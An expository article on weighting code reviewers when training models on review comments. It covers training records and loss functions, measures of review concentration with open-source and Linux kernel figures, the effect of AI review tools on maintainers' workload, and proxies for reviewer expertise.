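# Weighting code reviewers in training data when a few maintainers do most of the reviewing

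## How code review comments become training data

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before the project adopts it. Reviewers look for defects, unclear design and breaches of the project's rules, and attach comments to particular lines. Many open-source projects keep these comments in public, next to the code they refer to and what the author did in response, which makes them convenient for training models that write or review code. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 99 papers on code review tasks from 2015 to 2025. Nearly 60% of the datasets from the large language model era concern reviewing itself, rather than related tasks such as deciding which changes to look at first.

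A reviewer is anyone who comments on, approves or rejects someone else's proposed change. A maintainer has authority to accept or reject changes to all or part of a project. In many projects a few maintainers write most of the comments, so a model trained on those comments learns much of what counts as good code from a handful of people. How much harm this does depends on what they wrote and how the trainer turned it into data.

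### From submission to merge

In an invented example, a contributor named Tomas has written a function that a worker process uses to claim a job in an open-source job scheduler hosted on GitHub. He opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code base, submitted for review before anyone merges it.

```python
def claim(job, worker):
    if job.owner is None:
        job.owner = worker
        return True
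    return False
```

Ines, a maintainer, reads the diff (the line-by-line comparison of old and new code) and comments on the line with the condition: "Two workers can both pass this check before either sets the owner. Take the lock first." Tomas then pushes a revision.

```python
def claim(job, worker):
    with job.lock:
        if job.owner is None:
            job.owner = worker
            return True
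        return False
```

Ines approves the new version and merges it. *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2022) calls the exchange up to the revision a review round and represents it as three versions of the code: C0 before the contributor's change, C1 as first submitted, and C2 after the revision. A real pull request may go through several rounds and touch many files, but the paper's model, CodeReviewer, handles a single round, one block of changed lines at a time.

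Reviewing and merging require different permissions. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, anyone with read access can review, which in a public project means almost anyone, and a reviewer finishes by commenting, approving or requesting changes. Merging requires write access. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, administrators can also protect a branch so that a pull request needs a set number of approvals from people with write access before anyone can merge it. Under that rule, an administrator who requests changes must approve the pull request before it can be merged, unless the administrator is unavailable and someone with write access dismisses the review. Administrators can bypass these rules by default. Only a maintainer's comment can therefore hold up a change, even though a passer-by's comment can look the same on the page.

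A CODEOWNERS file in a repository helps determine who is asked to review a pull request. GitHub introduced the feature in 2017 (*Introducing code owners*). Each line of the file pairs a file pattern with one or more people or teams. Suppose the scheduler's file has the line `* @ines` and below it `/docs/ @ravi`. The last matching line takes precedence, so GitHub requests a review from Ravi when a pull request changes the documentation and from Ines when it changes anything else. Owners must have write access. A project can also require an owner's approval before merging. If a line lists several owners, one approval is enough, according to GitHub's *About code owners*.

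Lulla, Kula and Treude (2025), in *Automated Code Review Assignments*, found a CODEOWNERS file in only 675 (6.75%) of the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of the 645 files they could parse, 410 contained the catch-all pattern `*`, and the median file had only two rules. They report that adopting the file shifted review work away from core developers. They also found that projects follow the rules only moderately well, and that the declared owners often differ from the people who wrote at least 5% of a file's lines. A CODEOWNERS entry therefore states who is responsible for the code, and a trainer who uses it to measure who knows the code is making an extra assumption.

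### The records one exchange can yield

The simplest training record from Tomas's pull request pairs the code he first submitted with Ines's comment on it. A model receives the changed lines and learns to produce the comment. To build these pairs, Li and colleagues dropped comments written by the author of the change and kept only the earliest comment on each block of lines. About 118,000 pairs remained for training. Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues cleaned this data further in *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024). They removed comments by bots and comments that contained a code edit but no words, because a model trained with the latter tended to copy out chunks of the submitted code.

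The revision that follows a review comment provides a second record for training. Li and colleagues keep the first submission, the comment and the revised code together to train a model that carries out a reviewer's request. They assume that the comment helped bring about the later edit, and they discard cases where several comments and several edits run together. A trainer can also treat the two versions as a preference pair, with the revision as the better one. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) builds such pairs from ordinary commits (saved changes to a code base). A language model rewrites the code before and after each commit to make the difference stand out, and the later version becomes the chosen answer. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) mines single-file commits in a similar way for a collection of more than 350,000 preference pairs, which also draws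 on programming contests and model-written code. It keeps commits from merged pull requests that nobody later reverted, on the ground that merging amounts to human validation. That validation comes from whoever had the authority to merge, so a maintainer's preferences can enter the data even if the maintainer never wrote a comment.

The third record is a label, accept or reject, which a trainer can attach to different things. The simplest choice is the whole pull request, which Ines first sent back and then approved. Li and colleagues instead label blocks of code, treating a block that drew a comment as suspect and one that drew none as correct. A lack of comments is weak evidence of quality, since the reviewer may have been in a hurry. A trainer can also label each comment by whether the author acted on it. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) sorted 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, an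 AI review tool, according to how developers responded. Developers accepted 36.4%, discussed 7.3% and rejected 56.3%. The rejected comments include some that were wrong and some that went against the developer's preferences, and a model trained only on the label can't distinguish them.

These records correspond loosely to the three tasks that Li and colleagues defined: judging a change, commenting on it and revising it. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) keeps the three tasks and specifies more precisely how much context the model receives, from a fragment of code up to the whole review. None of the records described so far needs to include the reviewer's name.

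### Two loss functions

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model's predictions fit a record, and training adjusts the model to bring the number down. For the pair of code and comment, Li and colleagues use the standard supervised loss for text:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{k} \log P(w_t \mid c, w_{<t})$$

Here $c$ is the code change, $w_t$ is the comment's token number $t$ (a word or piece of a word), $w_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $k$ is the number of tokens in the comment. Suppose the comment is "Lock this first", each word is one token, and the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 = 2.30. If training raises the middle probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 1.61. The sum covers only the comment's tokens, so the code serves only as context. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*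 (2025) describes this general practice, called masking the prompt. The loss falls as the model gives higher probability to what the reviewer wrote, whether or not the reviewer was right.

Preference pairs usually serve to train a reward model, which is a model trained on human judgements to score outputs, whose scores then help to train another model. In its common form it is a language model with a small added layer that turns a piece of text into a single number. The standard way to fit it comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers one item to another depends on the difference between their scores. With $x$ for the task, $y_c$ for the chosen version, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $r$ for the score, the loss is

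$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the reward model scores Tomas's revision at 1.2 and his first submission at 0.2, the difference is 1, the predicted probability that the revision is better is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31. Adding 5 to both scores would not change the probability or the loss. The formula includes the task and the two versions but not the judge, so it treats every judge's comparisons as noisy measurements of the same underlying quality.

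For accept or reject labels, a trainer can use a simpler loss that doesn't need pairs. If the model gives a comment a 0.8 probability of being accepted, the loss is −log 0.8 = 0.22 if the author accepted it and −log 0.2 = 1.61 if not. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025) evaluates a reward model that sorts reviews into good and bad, and *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) uses rewards to improve a model that writes review comments.

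### Equal weight per comment

A trainer ordinarily averages the loss over all the records. That looks neutral, but the average can be regrouped by reviewer. If reviewer $j$ wrote $n_j$ of the $N$ comments, and the model's average loss on that person's comments is $\bar{\ell}_j$, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}\,\bar{\ell}_j$$

Each reviewer counts in proportion to the number of comments they wrote. Say the scheduler project has 1,000 comments, 500 by Ines and 20 each by 25 other people. Ines's comments then make up 50% of the objective, and each colleague's make up 2%. Long comments also count more than short ones, because the supervised loss adds up over tokens, unless the trainer divides by length.

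A reviewer's weight is the factor by which a trainer multiplies each of their comments. Their influence share is their number of comments times their weight, divided by the sum of that product over all reviewers. Uniform training sets every weight to 1. Lin and colleagues observe that all earlier work on generating review comments, including CodeReviewer, had used uniform training, and they tried weights that rise with a reviewer's experience in the project. Another option is to divide each comment's weight by the number of comments its reviewer wrote. Ines and each of her colleagues would then have the same share, 3.8%, but someone who commented only once, to correct a spelling mistake, would also get an equal share if the data included such a person. Any weighting scheme, including the uniform default, involves a judgement about whose reviews should count.

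Filtering also changes how much weight each reviewer gets. Keeping only the earliest comment on a block of code gives later comments a weight of zero, which favours whoever answers first. In a project whose CODEOWNERS file sends every request to the same person, the first to answer may well be the reviewer who already writes the most comments.

### One maintainer, two kinds of comment

Ines is good at concurrency, meaning code in which several processes run at once and can interfere with each other. Many of her 500 comments catch real bugs of the kind in Tomas's first version, which other reviewers tend to miss. She also insists on early returns: a function should deal with the exceptional case first and leave, so that the main path stays unindented. On a later pull request she would have the corrected function rewritten like this:

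```python
def claim(job, worker):
    with job.lock:
        if job.owner is not None:
            return False
        job.owner = worker
        return True
```

The behaviour is identical to that of the version she approved, but her request is still an ordinary comment on a line of code. The author makes the edit because the change cannot easily go in without her approval, and she merges it. This produces the same set of training data as the lock did: a code-and-comment pair, a before-and-after pair with the early return as the preferred version, and a label that marks the comment as accepted.

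Suppose the data contain many comparisons between nested code and its early-return equivalent. Half come from Ines, who always prefers the early return, and half from colleagues who split evenly, so early returns win 75% of the comparisons. A reward model minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss when its predicted probability matches that figure, which means scoring the early return log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 points higher. Without Ines's comparisons, the gap would be zero. The model has learned her preference as a property of good code, although her colleagues are evenly split on it. Lowering her weight would reduce both this gap and the influence of her concurrency comments, and raising it would increase both.

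Ines's comments fall into three categories. A shared standard is a judgement about code that competent reviewers would generally agree on, such as "two workers must not both claim the same job". A project convention is a rule that the reviewers of one project or module apply in common. If the scheduler's other reviewers also asked for early returns, Ines would be enforcing a convention, which a model should learn for work on the scheduler but not carry over to other projects. Taste is one reviewer's preference that equally competent colleagues on the same project do not share. Ines's preference for early returns is a matter of taste, because her colleagues are evenly split on it.

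Actual review data contain comments at both ends of this range. Lin and colleagues give two examples. A reviewer who had reviewed 37% of the past pull requests in that part of the code warned of a crash when a value is null (missing), while a reviewer with almost no history there commented that a full stop would look better than a semicolon. Weighting by experience would help in these examples because the more experienced reviewer made the more substantive comment. Ines is a harder case because a weight attached to her name applies equally to her comments about bugs and her comments about early returns.

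*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) also gives direct evidence that skilled programmers differ when correctness is not at stake. In the study, 73 experts compared 2,944 pairs of working Python solutions that differed in commenting, modularity, complexity or readability. Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), and two ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average. Random ratings would differ by 1.94. The experts disagreed almost that much about how heavily to comment code (1.93) and somewhat less about readability (1.49).

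It is harder to say how much of that spread reflects taste rather than convention. The raters did not work on a common project, so some may have applied the conventions of their own workplaces. In a separate survey by Mokhova and colleagues, 25 software engineers reported that company and project requirements influence all four kinds of preference. Telling convention from taste requires knowing what other reviewers in the same project ask for, and a single pair of code and comment does not contain that information.

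## Measuring how concentrated the reviews are

How much of Ines's taste a model picks up depends partly on how many other people reviewed the same code and how much they wrote. A trainer can measure both by auditing the review records before training starts. This involves merging each person's accounts, removing bots, deciding what counts as a review, counting reviews by person and by module, and then computing a measure of concentration. Cleaning comes first because an error there affects every later number.

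In a hypothetical project with 1,000 review comments by 23 people, reviewer A wrote 500, B wrote 200, C wrote 100, and the other 20 wrote 10 each.

### Preparing the counts

People review from both work and private accounts, change their usernames, and commit code under email addresses that match neither account. Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, linked the names in five large open-source projects by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one string into another. If the largest reviewer wrote 250 of 1,000 comments from each of two accounts and an auditor misses the second account, that reviewer seems to have written a quarter of the data when the true figure is half.

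Counting by email address also causes the opposite mistake when several people share an address, because it treats them as one person. Jakub Kicinski, a maintainer of the Linux kernel's networking code, compiles statistics on its developers' mailing list, netdev, for each kernel release. Kicinski (2026), in *[ANN] netdev development stats for 7.1*, noticed that some authors of semi-automated fixes shared an email address.

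To find bots, Hajari and colleagues ranked users by number of commits, searched for names containing "bot", and then read the suspected bots' comments on pull requests. GitHub also shows the word "bot" after the name of an automated account. A trainer should also rank accounts by number of comments, since a bot that only reviews may never commit anything.

The definition of a review depends on what the auditor wants to know. Hajari and colleagues counted someone as a reviewer of a pull request if they commented on one of its files, asked for changes, or approved or rejected it. They excluded comments made after the merge and unmerged pull requests. Those choices suit a study of workload but are less suited to training, because an approval without a comment adds no text to the training data, and a rejected pull request may contain a maintainer's most forceful comments. The safest rule is to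 count whatever enters the loss function, which means comments for a model that writes comments (or tokens, if long comments count for more) and merge decisions for preference pairs taken from merged code.

The last preparatory step is to count comments by module as well as for the whole project. Suppose half of the example's comments concern a storage module, where A wrote 450 and five of the minor reviewers wrote 10 each. In the rest of the project, A wrote 50, B wrote 200, C wrote 100, and the other fifteen wrote 150 in total. A's share is 50% across the project but 90% in storage, so a model trained on these comments will have learned about storage code almost entirely from A.

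Knowledge of a project can be even more concentrated at the level of single files. Hajari and colleagues counted the files that at most one active developer had ever changed or reviewed. These made up 33% of files on average across the five projects they studied, compared with 80% when they counted only authors as knowing a file. Reviewing therefore does spread knowledge, but for a third of the files, at most one active developer could review a change from experience.

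### Four measures on one example

The simplest measure is the share of the work done by the most active 20% of reviewers. In the example, 20% of the 23 reviewers is 4.6, which the auditor has to round to five. Those five wrote 820 comments, or 82% of the total.

A Lorenz curve shows the whole distribution without a cut-off. Economists use it to show how unevenly income is spread. Hajari and colleagues adapted it to reviewing by putting the percentage of reviewers on one axis, starting with the most active, and the percentage of reviews on the other. In the example, the curve passes 50% of the comments at the first reviewer (4% of the people), 70% at the second and 80% at the third, then climbs in a straight line to 100%. If everyone wrote the same amount, the curve would be the diagonal.

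The Gini coefficient reduces the curve to one number. It is the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the area under the diagonal. For the example, the area under the curve is 0.852 and the area under the diagonal is 0.5, so

$$G = \frac{0.852 - 0.5}{0.5} = 0.70$$

The coefficient is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person in a large group does everything.

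The fourth measure, the effective number of reviewers, is one divided by the sum of the squared influence shares. With $s_j$ for the share of reviewer $j$, and every comment weighted equally,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j s_j^2} = \frac{1}{0.5^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 + 20 \times 0.01^2} = \frac{1}{0.302} = 3.3$$

Although 23 people took part, the comments are as concentrated as if 3.3 people had written equal amounts. The sum in the denominator, which economists call the Herfindahl index when they apply it to firms in a market, is the chance that the same person wrote two comments drawn at random with replacement, here 30%. The storage module has an effective number of 1.2 and the rest of the project 4.6. If the auditor had missed A's second account, the figure for the whole project would have been 5.6.

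These measures can give opposite results. If 77 newcomers each add one comment to the example, the top 20% of reviewers account for 90% of the comments and the Gini coefficient rises to 0.85, which suggests more concentration. But the effective number also rises, from 3.3 to 3.8, which suggests less. The Gini coefficient rises because the newcomers make the group more unequal. The effective number depends on how the comments are spread, and it rises because A's share falls from 50% to 46%. Conversely, a project with only two reviewers who split the work evenly has a Gini coefficient of 0, meaning perfect equality, but an effective number of only 2.

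The effective number of reviewers, together with the largest single share, is the better guide because the trainer's loss is a sum over comments. The effective number also works unchanged when the trainer gives reviewers different weights, because influence shares already include those weights. The other three measures are still worth computing because published studies use them.

### Five large open-source projects

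Hajari and colleagues provide the most detailed public figures. They looked for projects with more than 10,000 pull requests, at least four years of history, at least 10,000 files, and reviews on at least a quarter of the commits. Five qualified: CoreFX and CoreCLR, the libraries and runtime of Microsoft's .NET platform; Roslyn, its compiler; Rust, a programming language; and Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines. Together, these projects had over 80,000 reviewed pull requests.

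| Project | Reviewed pull requests | Share of reviews by the top 20% of reviewers | Reviews per month, median reviewer | Reviews per month, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreFX | 13,499 | 82% | 2 | 28 |
| CoreCLR | 10,250 | 75% | 2 | 25 |
| Roslyn | 8,646 | 76% | 4 | 51 |
| Rust | 17,499 | 84% | 2 | 34 |
| Kubernetes | 32,400 | 82% | 3 | 37 |

In every project, the 95th-percentile load, which only one reviewer in twenty exceeds, is more than ten times the median. Hajari and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar pattern in six projects, including Apache and Linux, where the median reviewer took part in two or three reviews a month and those at the 95th percentile in 13 to 36. They also cite interviews at Mozilla, where the top reviewers handled 11 to 20 reviews a week. In their own data, the 95th percentile is 11 to 24 reviews a week.

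The top fifth of reviewers can do 80% of the reviews whether or not one person dominates. Suppose the top 20 of 100 reviewers do 80% of the reviews. The effective number of reviewers is 31 if the top 20 and the other 80 each split their share evenly, but below 2 if one of the 20 does nearly all of that group's share. The Rust data narrow this down a little, since 1.5% of the developers did about a quarter of the reviews, which points to a small leading group. But the effective number also depends on how that group divides its work, so calculating it requires counts per person.

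These figures count reviews, which vary in how much text they contain. One reviewer may approve twenty pull requests without commenting while another writes twenty comments on a single change, so the top fifth's share of the training text could be higher or lower than 80%. The five projects were also chosen for their large size. A project with six regular reviewers has an effective number of at most six, however evenly they divide the work.

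### The Linux kernel and its networking code

The Linux kernel looks quite different at first. Many of its commits carry a "Reviewed-by" line crediting someone who examined the change. Jonathan Corbet counts these credits for each release at LWN, a news site about Linux. The table draws on *Development statistics for the 6.15 kernel* (Corbet, 2025), *Some 6.16 development statistics* (Corbet, 2025), *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) and *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026). The last column is the top reviewer's credits divided by all commits in the release.

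| Release | Commits | Commits with a review credit | Top reviewer's credits | Share of all commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.15 (May 2025) | 14,612 | 50% | 271 | 1.9% |
| 6.16 (July 2025) | 14,639 | 51% | 254 | 1.7% |
| 6.19 (February 2026) | 14,344 | 56% | 310 | 2.2% |
| 7.0 (April 2026) | 14,251 | 54% | 197 | 1.4% |

The top reviewer's share of all review credits is somewhat larger, at 2.8% in release 6.19, because almost half of the commits have no credit. Even so, the work is spread widely. LWN lists sixteen reviewers for that release, who received about 2,300 of roughly 11,000 credits, and no other reviewer can have received more than 105. Even if the remaining credits were as concentrated as that limit allows, the effective number of reviewers would be above 90.

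But the kernel is really many projects in one repository, and the top reviewer changes depending on which subsystem is busy. In 6.15 it was Simon Horman, who reviewed just over four networking patches a day. In 6.16 and 7.0 it was Dmitry Baryshkov, whose reviews in 6.16 mostly concerned Qualcomm devices. In 6.19 it was Charles Keepax, with 310 credits, mostly for sound drivers. *More development statistics*, a post on the kernel developers' blog, argues for counting by subsystem because a list of twenty names leaves out most of the thousands of people involved in a release.

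The networking statistics in netdev (2026) cover the twelve months to 29 March 2026, when 1,195 people commented on patches. Kicinski, who compiled the list of reviewers, ranked first with an average of 74 review messages a week. Horman averaged 45, Andrew Lunn 39 and Paolo Abeni 21. The fifty most active reviewers together wrote about 400 messages a week. A second list, which groups reviewers by employer, totals about 500 because it includes colleagues outside the top fifty. Using 500 as the total, Kicinski wrote about 15% of the review messages, the top four wrote 36%, and the effective number of reviewers is about 23. The true concentration is slightly lower because even the second list leaves out the smallest contributors.

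Reviewing is much more concentrated in networking than in the kernel as a whole, with 23 effective reviewers against more than 90. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because kernel-wide credits go to people who were satisfied with a patch in the end, while the networking figures include messages about patches that failed. Still, a difference this large is hard to attribute to method alone. A trainer who computes one figure for all kernel reviews would conclude that no reviewer matters much, even though the model would have learned about network drivers largely from four people.

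Reviewers at Red Hat and Meta together wrote about 40% of the networking messages. Colleagues at one company may share habits that other reviewers don't, so the figure of 23 may overstate the number of independent views in the data.

Authority to accept patches is more concentrated than reviewing. A maintainer who takes someone else's patch into their own repository adds a "Signed-off-by" line. According to Corbet, Kicinski added 955 of these in 6.15, or 7.0% of all sign-offs by people other than the author. Corbet's figures for 6.19 show Kicinski with 991 (7.5%) and second-placed Mark Brown with 946 (7.2%). Both shares are more than twice the top reviewer's share of review credits. Preference pairs built from merged commits are a sample of these decisions, so the audit for that data set should count the people who merged the commits.

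### Inside companies

Much less is public about review inside companies. Hajari and colleagues cite a study by Microsoft researchers of a tool that suggests reviewers, in which the average developer had between 1.3 and 2.7 open reviews a day on small projects and 8.4 on a large one. The study published neither the median nor the skew, so we can't tell from its averages whether a few people did most of the reviewing or everyone did an equal share. The open-source projects had daily averages close to those of Microsoft's small projects, from 1.8 to 2.9, yet their median reviewer had only one or two reviews a day, and those at the 95th percentile had between five and eight.

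The nearest substitute is the three .NET projects, which a company leads in public. The top fifth of reviewers did 75% to 82% of the reviews in these projects, compared with 82% and 84% in the two community-led projects. That suggests company leadership doesn't remove the skew. However, outsiders can also contribute to the .NET projects, and a team that reviews only its own colleagues' code may behave differently.

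Corbet reports that maintainers at Meta handled one in eight patches in the 6.15 kernel, and Google's developers handled nearly as many. These figures show how much influence the two companies have over a shared project, but they don't measure how concentrated reviewing is in the companies' own repositories. A trainer with access to those repositories would have to run the audit there from scratch.

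### What declared ownership does

A project can change how concentrated its reviews are by listing who reviews what in a CODEOWNERS file. Lulla and colleagues studied 844,492 pull requests from 222 repositories and found that these files move review work away from core developers. They fitted one trend to the year before a project adopted the file and another to the year after, left out the month on either side of adoption, and looked for a jump at that date. This regression discontinuity design depends on nothing else changing abruptly at the same time, which is doubtful if a project adopts the file as part of a wider reorganisation.

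After projects adopted a code owners file, pull requests tended to merge sooner, with fewer comments and fewer reviewers. The designated owners wrote and merged less code themselves and took on more oversight. Adoption can spread reviewing or concentrate it, depending on who the owners are. Suppose the file in the example project assigns half of A's reviews to one of the twenty minor reviewers, who then writes 260 comments while A writes 250. The effective number of reviewers rises from 3.3 to 5.5. If a catch-all rule instead assigns B's and C's reviews to A, who then writes 800 comments, it falls to 1.6.

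A trainer can't tell from an average over 222 repositories which of these happened in a given project. But the commit history shows when the file appeared, so the auditor can compute the effective number separately for the periods before and after. The same split is useful when a leading reviewer joins or leaves.

### How AI tools have changed the load

Code now takes less effort to write, but people still have to review it. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened to open-source projects owned by Microsoft after GitHub released a preview of its coding assistant, Copilot, in June 2021. The preview officially supported only some programming languages, so the study could take the change in monthly activity among contributors who worked mainly in those languages and subtract the change among contributors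 who didn't. This method is called difference-in-differences.

Core contributors made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more. Among peripheral contributors, especially those who had contributed least before, commits rose by 43.5% and pull requests by 17.7%. Pull requests needed 2.4% more rework before they could be merged. The study measured exposure to Copilot rather than actual use, and its estimates would also include the effects of anything else that affected the supported languages at the time. The Copilot of 2021 suggested code while a person typed, whereas current agents can write a whole pull request, so these percentages are a poor guide to the size of the effect today.

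The 6.5% increase has little effect on concentration. If A reviewed 6.5% more and nobody else changed, A's share of the comments would rise from 50% to 51.6%. The fall in commits matters more, because a trainer who judges expertise by authorship would conclude that the most active reviewers were becoming less expert.

Kicinski (2026), in *[ANN] netdev development stats for 7.0 (and some AI review thoughts)*, reports that AI reviewers read every submission to the networking list for the first time in the cycle that led to kernel 7.0. After looking at internal graphs, he estimated that about 13% of the AI reviews were completely wrong or not worth reporting, and judged that on balance they caught many valid problems. The average patch series went through 2.24 revisions, up from 1.96, and human reviewing declined slightly. He hoped that the AI reviews had not caused the decline, but his data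 can't show whether they did, because the cycle also included the winter break.

Two months later Kicinski's tone had changed. In the 7.1 cycle the list carried 318 messages a day, 21% more than in the 6.18 cycle, which he used as a benchmark because the year's last release is usually the biggest. The number of people with no commit yet, or less than three months since their first, rose by 59. A second AI review system, Sashiko, had arrived. It seemed better at finding bugs, but most of them had nothing to do with the patch under review, and it also reported possible problems with low confidence. Kicinski wrote that maintainers were spending around half of their time trying to disprove AI reviews. Nobody had timed the work, and this is one maintainer's estimate from a passage he called a rant.

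His counts are firmer evidence of who did the extra reviewing. Between the 7.0 and 7.1 cycles, his own review messages rose from 69 to 112 a week (62%), while those of the other fourteen people in the top fifteen rose from 162 to 230 combined (42%). Among all fifteen, the effective number of reviewers fell from 7.3 to 6.4. The share of changes reviewed by someone from a different company fell to 42.9%, the lowest on record, compared with 53% over the twelve months to March. Two cycles are too few to establish a trend, and the first was unusually quiet, but the figures fit the idea that when patches surge, the extra reviewing falls mostly on the people who already review the most.

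Developers in other parts of the kernel have complained of the same pressure. In July 2026, a notice to developers of BPF, a facility for running small programs inside the kernel, asked contributors not to spam a "few overloaded maintainers and reviewers". According to *[ANN] Summer vacations and "Won't Fix" bugs* (2026), three out of four patches generated with AI and submitted without much thought were wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that a reviewer of the kernel's memory management code gave up the role over the volume of AI-written patches. In November 2026, however, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, suggested that the worst of the flood might be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026).

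A reviewer's departure matters more to a data set when the effective number is low. If A left the example project and the others carried on as before, B would become the largest reviewer, with 40% of the new comments. A model trained on the full history would still learn mostly from A, who would no longer decide anything in the project.

### AI comments in the review record

Removing bots used to be a minor part of the audit but is now one of the largest steps, since an AI system may comment on any pull request, including those that another AI system wrote. The usual measures can miss this problem. If a review bot adds 1,000 comments to the example project and the auditor counts it as a person, the effective number falls only from 3.3 to 3.1, so the audit seems sound. But A's apparent share drops from 50% to 25%, and half of the supposed human judgement comes from a model.

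Deleting bot accounts from the data doesn't remove every model-written comment, because some people paste a model's comments under their own names. If a reviewer suddenly starts writing much more, or more uniformly, that is a reason to read a sample of their comments by hand.

A bot's advice can also remain in the code after its comments are removed. Sashiko's reviews are public immediately, and Kicinski describes people reacting to them right away and often building incorrect feedback into their patches. If a trainer removes the AI comment but keeps the revision that followed it, a model trained on the before-and-after pair still learns the bot's advice, now attributed to whoever merged the change. It is safer to drop, or at least mark, any revision that followed an AI comment on the same lines. To do this, the trainer should keep the bot comments, with their times and positions, until the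 pairs are built.

Human comments have changed as well. A maintainer who spends hours disproving AI reviews writes many comments about the AI's claims and fewer about the code. A reply such as "This can't happen, the caller holds the lock" is useful next to the claim it answers, but once the trainer removes that claim, the training data no longer shows what the reviewer was objecting to. The busiest maintainers are likely to write most of these replies, so the comments a trainer would most like to keep will be affected most. Counting replies to bots separately from comments on code shows how much of a maintainer's recent output is affected.

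Kicinski's statistics for the networking project include a review score, roughly the number of patches someone reviewed minus the number they posted. Faced with the volume of patches in 7.1, he began to rank incoming patches partly by the score of the author's company, and a negative score can now delay a review by up to two days. This rewards companies for reviewing other people's code, which could broaden the pool of reviewers, but it also rewards reviews written mainly for the score. Counting messages or credits does not separate those reviews from the rest.

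## Estimating a reviewer's expertise

To weight comments by reviewer expertise, a trainer needs to estimate how likely each reviewer's comments are to be correct and important. Nobody can judge more than 100,000 comments by hand, so researchers use proxies computed from a project's records. Most of these measure how much of the code's history a person has written or reviewed. Others use the project's list of owners or count how often authors acted on the person's earlier comments.

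### Shares of past work

Lin and colleagues use two shares. Authoring ownership is the share of past commits that one person wrote, and review ownership is the share of past pull requests that the person reviewed. For a reviewer $d$, a part of the code $g$ and a comment written at time $t$,

$$A_d(g,t) = \frac{\text{commits to } g \text{ by } d \text{ before } t}{\text{all commits to } g \text{ before } t}$$

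$$R_d(g,t) = \frac{\text{pull requests to } g \text{ closed before } t \text{ on which } d \text{ commented}}{\text{all pull requests to } g \text{ closed before } t}$$

The part of the code can be the whole repository, a subsystem (a top-level directory) or a package (the folder that directly contains the file). For the file `core/locks/claim.py`, the subsystem is `core` and the package is `core/locks`. A commit or pull request belongs to every subsystem and package in which it changes at least one file.

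Measuring ownership by package rather than by repository changes who looks like an expert. In Lin and colleagues' training data, the correlation between the repository and package figures was 0.58 for authoring ownership and 0.67 for review ownership, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In their example of the null-value crash, the reviewer's 37% was for the package, and the same person had reviewed only 3% of pull requests in the repository. For the reviewer who objected to a semicolon, the figures were close to 0% and 1%. Package ownership therefore separates the two reviewers much more clearly than repository ownership does.

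Hajari and colleagues compute similar shares for the exact files in a change, to recommend reviewers for it. They calculate review ownership by dividing by the total number of reviews rather than the number of pull requests. Suppose Ines and Ravi both commented on all ten pull requests to a package. Each has a review ownership of 1.0 by Lin and colleagues' formula and 0.5 by Hajari and colleagues'. The first formula is the better guide to expertise, because Ines learned no less about the code when Ravi reviewed it too.

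A third option, used by Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, is to add the pull requests a developer wrote to those the developer reviewed, and divide by all closed pull requests in the repository. They avoid counting commits because some people split their work into many small commits while others make one large one. They also note that developers often commit less after moving into core roles, where they spend more time on coordination and review.

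### Scores that favour recent work

Someone who wrote half a package five years ago and has not looked at it since keeps a high ownership share until other people's work lowers it. Two tools for recommending reviewers, cHRev and WhoDo, account for time. The formulas below follow Hajari and colleagues' re-implementations.

For each file in a change, cHRev adds three terms:

$$x_d = \frac{C_d}{C} + \frac{W_d}{W} + \frac{1}{|T_d - T| + 1}$$

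Here $C_d$ is the number of review comments the person has made on the file, $W_d$ is the number of working days on which they commented, and $T_d$ is the day of their latest comment. $C$ and $W$ are the totals for everyone, and $T$ is the day of anyone's latest comment. A file contributes at most 3 points, and the tool sums the points over all files in the change. The last term measures recency relative to the latest comment on the file, so whoever commented last gets the maximum score for recency, even if that comment is three years old.

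Asthana, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *WhoDo*, describe a recommender built at Microsoft. It divides the number of times a person changed or reviewed something by the number of days since they last did so:

$$S_d = \sum_{z} \left( \frac{n^{\text{change}}_d(z)}{t^{\text{change}}_d(z)} + \frac{n^{\text{review}}_d(z)}{t^{\text{review}}_d(z)} \right)$$

The sum covers the files in the change and the directories that contain them. WhoDo then divides the score by $e^{0.5k}$, where $k$ is the number of reviews the person has open. This penalty is meant to spread work around, so a trainer estimating expertise should leave it out.

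### Declared owners and track records

A CODEOWNERS file gives a yes-or-no measure of expertise. Lulla and colleagues found that these files typically cover either at most 10% of a repository or at least 90% of it. Files in the first group leave most of the code without a measure, while those in the second often have a single catch-all rule that names the same people for everything. The next most common rules protect workflow settings and documentation, where deep knowledge of the program matters less.

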